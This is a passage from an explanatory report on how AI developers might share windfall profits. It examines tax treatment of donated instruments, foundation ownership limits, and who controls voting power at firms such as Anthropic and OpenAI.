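Section 163(l) separately bars a company from deducting interest on a bond if the company must pay a substantial part of the principal or interest in its own shares, or may choose to. If only the holder can choose shares, the ban applies when the holder is substantially certain to do so. Congress enacted the section in 1997 because, according to The Tax Adviser, companies could issue debt that looked more like shares and still deduct the interest.

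A windfall CoCo falls between these cases, because the company must deliver shares but only after an event that will probably never happen. Which case applies hardly matters for a donated bond that pays almost no interest, but it would matter for CoCos that a developer sold to investors. Another rule, section 249, generally bars the company from deducting the amount by which the shares are worth more than the debt they replace, so the $2.4 trillion would not count as a cost of borrowing.

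A developer might instead issue a bond that pays the charity extra cash interest in windfall years. The developer's deduction for interest is not subject to the 9% maximum for gifts, though it is generally limited to 30% of adjusted taxable income. But interest is payment for the use of money, so if a charity lent $1 million and later received $258 billion in a year, the IRS would have good grounds to treat nearly all of it as a gift.

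### What recipients owe

A public charity owes no income tax on a gift and normally none on the dividends, interest or gains it earns from that gift. To qualify as one, a distributor usually needs to get about a third of its support from the public, and gifts from any one donor count toward that third only up to 2% of its total support. A distributor funded entirely by one developer would fail this test and, unless it qualified in another way, would be a private foundation.

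A private foundation pays a tax of 1.39% on its net investment income. A foundation that held a fifth of a windfall company's shares might receive $195 billion a year in dividends, on which it would owe about $2.7 billion. A foundation must also spend about 5% of the value of its investments each year, so it might have to sell shares if the company paid no dividends.

The self-dealing rules are a bigger obstacle for warrants. They restrict transactions between a foundation and its main donors, so a foundation that paid a developer cash for shares could be breaking them. In its 2005 letter, the IRS let the foundation either give up some of the shares instead of paying or transfer the options to an unrelated charity that would exercise them. The IRS also exempted the foundation's gain on selling options from the tax on investment income, but Congress broadened that tax in 2006, so that exemption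 may no longer hold.

A federal wealth fund would pay no federal income tax. But a company can deduct gifts to the government for public purposes, so the Treasury would bear part of the cost of any gift to itself. If OpenAI donated shares worth $42.6 billion and could eventually deduct their full value, its tax bills would fall by about $8.9 billion. The charitable deduction would not apply to a compulsory levy paid in shares, because a levy is not a gift.

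Foreign recipients can lose much more. Companies generally cannot deduct gifts made directly to foreign charities. The United States also withholds 30% of dividends paid to foreign shareholders unless a treaty or an exemption applies. Withholding on $195 billion of dividends would be about $58 billion. Foreign governments are usually exempt from this withholding on dividends from companies they do not control.

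Most foreign lenders owe no American tax on ordinary interest, but interest that depends on the borrower's profits is not exempt. A foreign holder of a bond with windfall interest could therefore lose 30% of each payment to tax. However, Bilzin Sumberg's *Tax Considerations for Contingent Interest and Convertible Debt in Cross-Border Lending Transactions* (2024) notes that most modern tax treaties have provisions for contingent interest.

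Citizens would probably owe income tax on payments from a public fund, as Alaskans do on theirs. Someone who pays tax at 22% would keep $780 of a $1,000 payment unless Congress exempted it. Money that a charity gives to people in need is usually tax free. Withdrawals from Trump accounts can be taxed, but under current law the government couldn't put a developer's shares into a child's account in the first place. The 2025 law that created the accounts allows them to hold only funds that track broad indexes of American shares until the child turns 18.

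### How much of a company a foundation may own

Section 4943 of the tax code limits a private foundation's stake in any one business. The foundation and its insiders, whom the law calls disqualified persons, may together hold up to 20% of the votes. The limit rises to 35% if the foundation can show that unrelated people effectively control the company.

Insiders include the foundation's managers, its large donors and their families. If a large donor is a company, anyone with more than 20% of its votes is also an insider. A founder with 10% of the votes might therefore not count as an insider, but would after joining the foundation's board.

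Nonvoting shares do not use up the 20%. A foundation can hold any number of them, provided that the insiders have no more than 20% of the votes:

| Votes held by insiders | Voting shares the foundation may keep | Nonvoting shares it may keep |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | No limit |
| 12% | 8% | No limit |
| More than 20% | None, apart from a small exception | None, apart from the same exception |

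The exception lets a foundation hold up to 2% of a company's votes and 2% of the total value of its shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta, so a private foundation funded by Meta could keep at most 2% of the company, even in nonvoting shares. Nonvoting shares therefore let a foundation keep more than 2% of a company with dispersed control, but not of one that its founder controls.

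A foundation's share of the votes is measured by its power to elect directors. If it holds a fifth of a class of shares that elects three of a company's eight directors, it has 7.5% of the votes. Warrants and convertible bonds do not count as shares until the holder exercises or converts them, so a foundation can hold them for decades and then suddenly exceed the limit.

Suppose a CoCo converts into shares worth $2.4 trillion that carry 20% of a company's votes, and the foundation's insiders already hold 10%. Under the 20% limit, the foundation may keep only half of its shares and has to dispose of the other $1.2 trillion. A foundation that exceeds the limit because of a gift generally has five years to dispose of the excess, and the IRS can allow another five if the gift is unusually large. If the foundation misses the deadline, it owes a tax of 10% of the excess's value, and later 200%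 if it still hasn't disposed of the shares. A CoCo that converted into nonvoting shares would avoid the forced sale in this example.

### The instruments compared

The table assumes the recipient is an American private foundation. "Gift limits" means the 1% floor and the maximum of 9% or 10% of taxable income.

| Instrument | Company's deduction at signing | Company's deduction later | Main rule for the foundation | Least settled question |
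|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash pledge | None | Each payment, within the gift limits; all of it if a business expense | 1.39% tax on what it earns by investing the money | Whether benefits at signing can make a later payment a business expense |
| Warrant | None | Value of the shares minus the exercise price, within the gift limits | It should not pay the company cash to exercise | How an unexercised warrant counts toward the 5% spending rule |
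| Junior shares | Value at signing, often small, within the gift limits | None | Section 4943 applies from the start | What the shares are worth at signing |
| Donated nonvoting shares | Market value, within the gift limits | None, including on dividends | No limit on the stake if insiders have 20% of the votes or less | How much the lack of votes reduces the value |
| CoCo | None | Perhaps the value of the shares on conversion, within the gift limits | Section 4943 applies after conversion | Whether it is debt, and which rules for contingent payments fit |
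| Bond with windfall interest | None | Interest if the loan is real, otherwise a gift | 1.39% tax if the payments are interest | How much the charity must lend for the payments to count as interest |

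## Who gets the votes

A charity or public fund with nonvoting shares would receive its part of a windfall, but other people would still choose the directors. Those directors decide how fast the company builds more capable systems, how much it tests them and who may use them. Many supporters of public ownership care at least as much about having a say in these decisions as about the money.

### Why the Windfall Clause avoids votes

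O'Keefe and colleagues wanted any shares issued under their Windfall Clause to be nonvoting, mainly to avoid the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors who hand over control of a company to seek the best price for it. An existing controlling shareholder has more freedom to hand over control, but not to someone who seems likely to loot the company. A court might well see a charity as a likely looter if the charity planned to take assets out of the company for good causes.

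A charity that gained control would also owe duties to the remaining shareholders. It could make the company pay large dividends, but only if every shareholder received a proportional part. The other owners could also complain that they had lost more than the charity's percentage of the company's value, since buyers usually pay extra for a controlling block of shares.

Voting stakes in several developers raise a competition problem. American law forbids share purchases that may substantially reduce competition. Suppose a fund owns half of each of two developers, and one takes customers worth $1 billion a year in profit from the other. The fund gains $500 million and loses $500 million, so it has little reason to elect directors who compete hard. Weaker competition might slow a dangerous race, but customers could pay more. A fund with nonvoting shares has the same financial interest but no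 power to act on it through the board.

Tax law also favors nonvoting shares, because a private foundation can often keep far more of them than voting shares. But O'Keefe and colleagues concede that their plan leaves control of advanced AI in private hands. They sympathize with people who find this unacceptable. They consider control a harder question and hope sharing profits will be a useful start.

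### Votes that nobody can sell

The Sovereign Automation Fund would share both dividends and votes. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist, outlined the idea in emails from January 2019 that O'Keefe and colleagues cite. A government or nonprofit would acquire shares in AI companies and pay the dividends to a chosen group, perhaps everyone in the world. Members of the group would also direct how the fund voted, and they could not sell or give away that right.

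The ban on selling addresses a weakness of ordinary shareholding. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, summarizes an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that a small shareholder who wants a company to behave well may still sell to a bidder who plans the opposite, because a few shares will not change the outcome. Nobody could buy out the fund's members. But each member's vote would have almost no effect on the result, so few would have much reason to study what they were voting on.

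The fund's influence would depend heavily on how it combined its members' votes. Suppose the fund holds 10% of a company's votes, and 60% of the fund's members want stricter safety tests. If the fund casts every vote with the majority, the side that wants the tests gains a net 10 percentage points. If it divides its votes in proportion, it casts 6% for and 4% against, for a net gain of 2 points. Voting as a bloc gives the public more weight, but it also lets anyone who can sway a narrow majority of members control all of the fund's votes.

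Aguirre argued that developers would get used to the fund from the start, whereas they might resist a Windfall Clause more strongly as large profits approached. However, starting early raises the expected cost. Directors might also fight a fund that tried to buy a large voting stake. They could use a "poison pill", which typically lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount once one investor's stake passes a limit, diluting that investor's stake. O'Keefe and colleagues put common limits at 10% to 15%, far below the stake needed for meaningful public control. Alphabet's share structure makes it impossible to buy control.

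A statute could override these defenses. According to the Hoover Institution, the Sanders bill, S. 4825, would give the government voting shares and board representation. An owner with exactly half the votes can block any proposal that needs a majority. It would also usually win the votes it wanted to pass, because the private owners of the other half would rarely all vote against it.

### Control without money at Anthropic

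Anthropic has created the reverse of a nonvoting share. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single Class T share, which elects and removes a majority of the directors but carries no claim on profits or sale value. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trustees are meant to be independent experts with no financial interest in the company. The initial public offering closed on November 20, as Anthropic (2026) announced, and the company now has five classes of ordinary shares:

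| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits and sale value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Full | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total while Class F exists |
| N | Business partners and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
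| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Under this structure, even voting shares would give an outside recipient little power. A charity with 5% of the Class A shares would have about 2.5% of the general vote and no say over the Trust's directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. It also gives evidence that investors tolerate such terms. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

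Anthropic has also put 846.8 million nonvoting Class N shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $82 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. Lichtenberg describes the fund as Anthropic's own, so this is not clearly a gift to an independent recipient. Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, so a buyer has no reason to pay less because the holder has no votes. Other donors could copy this feature.

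A charity can also hold voting shares without controlling the votes. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the shares of two charities.

### How much power the Trust has

The Trust is entitled to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats, and the founders can elect the other three directors through their Class F share. The Trust doesn't fully control one of its four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese article that relays a TechCrunch report. If the Trust chooses a new director for that seat, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the decision and put it to an employee vote.

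Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it.

The Trust had not used all of its power by the time of the offering. Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joined. Another of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, noted in October that the seat was still empty, leaving three Trust appointees among six directors. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

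In 2023, the outside lawyers who helped Anthropic design the Trust set out three ways to change its powers. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, wrote that:

- the trustees and the shareholders could agree on an amendment;
- the trustees and the directors could do so, but only until the Trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board;
- a large enough majority of shareholders could act without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time.

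These rules predate the public offering. The company's certificate of incorporation, as loops read it in October, gave shareholders no way to override the Trust, so any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. If the founders' votes counted in full and an amendment needed 75%, the founders would need about half of the remaining votes to pass one, and nobody could pass one without them.

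Changes to other voting rights can weaken the Trust even if its own rights stay the same. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Before the offering, holders of common and preferred shares elected the three directors whom the founders can now choose.

The trustees are also hard to hold to account. Anthropic picked the first ones, and the trustees now pick one another for one-year terms after consulting the company. Ordinary trusts have beneficiaries who can sue, but this one was set up to serve a purpose instead, and under the 2023 rules only the company and certain large, long-term shareholders can enforce it. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees for damaging the company but would be unlikely to sue them for allowing something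 unsafe but profitable. The four current trustees are a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they are suited to good governance in general rather than to AI safety.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal rights than Anthropic's Trust because it appoints all of OpenAI's directors. It also has a large stake in the company and a warrant. If a safety decision reduced OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a foundation with a 26% stake would lose $26 billion that it could have spent on charity, while Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing.

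It isn't obvious which arrangement works better. An owner with money at stake has a reason to pay close attention. *Amoral Drift* cites research finding that foundation-owned companies, which are more common in Europe, are relatively profitable and do best when the foundation's directors see themselves as owners. Other research supports some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers. OpenAI had very little separation when its restructuring closed, because the two boards were nearly the same.

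In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman, but it could not make the decision last. Employees threatened to resign in large numbers and take jobs at Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him soon left.

*Amoral Drift* attributes this to "superstakeholders", its term for hard-to-replace employees and suppliers with a large stake in the company's future profits. The dismissal put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares, which eventually valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. OpenAI also relied on Microsoft for computing power, and Altman had once said that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze the company's work. OpenAI and Anthropic had both protected their boards from shareholders, but the main threat came from superstakeholders.

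The chapter describes this account as partly speculative. Employees may have trusted Altman or thought the board was wrong, and one crisis is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, the board had clear legal authority but could not make its decision last. The votes carried some weight, because Microsoft had to negotiate with the directors and could not simply replace them.

The chapter's argument does not fit Anthropic neatly. The employees discussed in the chapter as a concern can have valuable shares, and they may also decide who gets the seventh board seat, which would give them a formal vote as well as the ability to leave. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares but are also large business partners, whereas a charity with the same shares would have no computing power or staff to withdraw.

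One of the chapter's remedies is a bond that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission. It resembles the contingent convertible bonds proposed for a windfall but has a different trigger. According to the chapter, such bonds would probably attract too few investors. A developer could still give one to a charity. It could also donate nonvoting shares that gain votes if the company breaks a specific safety promise. The owners would keep control as long as the company kept its promise, but someone independent would have to judge whether it had.

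### What an owner without votes can still do

O'Keefe and colleagues note that a company's managers would still owe duties to recipients who held nonvoting shares. Delaware law also gives a class of shares a vote on a charter amendment that would harm its special rights, even if those shares normally carry no vote. If the charter gives nonvoting shares the same claim on dividends as voting ones, the founders cannot pay themselves dividends without also paying the charity.

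Shareholders in a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI can sue directors for failing to weigh the company's public mission, but the people its products affect cannot. A charity with nonvoting shares might therefore be able to sue, though it would probably struggle to win because courts give directors wide discretion over how to balance profit and mission. The legal protections for nonvoting shareholders do much more to preserve the charity's money than to change how the company develops AI.

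### The state as owner and regulator

A regulator with a 50% stake in an AI developer would have ten times the financial conflict of interest it would have with a 5% stake, whether or not the shares carried votes.

Voting shares add another problem, because a government that holds them could change what a company does without making a rule. Regulators usually have to give public reasons, and companies can challenge them in court, but officials who can replace the directors may need only a private conversation. They might use that power to delay a dangerous model or to obtain information about the company's users.

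David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, has warned about the second possibility. *美国版“AI全民红利”*, a June 2026 article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that he argued nationalizing AI would speed up the merging of state and corporate power. He saw a serious risk that direct government ownership would lead to an all-encompassing system of surveillance and social credit. A government can already use laws, court orders and contracts to build such a system without owning shares, but voting shares would let it replace managers who refused to cooperate. The warning applies much less to a 5% stake without votes.

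The best reply is that somebody will control these companies in any case, and voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. Public ownership would also give citizens a say in matters that regulators often address late, such as which products a developer builds and how quickly it releases them. Under S. 4825, however, that say would be weak, because citizens would elect a president and a Congress, who would choose seven commissioners, who would vote for directors. The Sovereign Automation Fund, by contrast, would let people direct the votes themselves.

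Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s, when Social Security was expected to build up large reserves. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported the program, feared that investing them in companies would concentrate too much power in Washington, and many supporters of the New Deal shared his worry. Congress restricted the reserves to Treasury securities. Within four years, it had largely given up the plan to accumulate them.

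The Hoover Institution considers Canada's public pension fund a better model. The fund manages more than C$700 billion under a board chosen for its expertise, and the federal government cannot change the governing law without broad agreement among the provinces. S. 4825 limits how many commissioners may come from one party, but a later Congress could change that limit with an ordinary law. Norway's fund is also widely admired, but Norwegian politicians still argue over which companies it should exclude and how it should vote its shares.

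Those funds spread their money over many companies and can leave most business decisions to others. A fund with half the votes at every leading AI developer would have to decide who runs each company. Congress could instead give the fund nonvoting shares and give an independent body a share like Anthropic's Class T, which carries power over directors but no claim on profits. This would keep the officials who collect the dividends from choosing the directors, but someone would still have to appoint the independent body's members and have the power to remove them.
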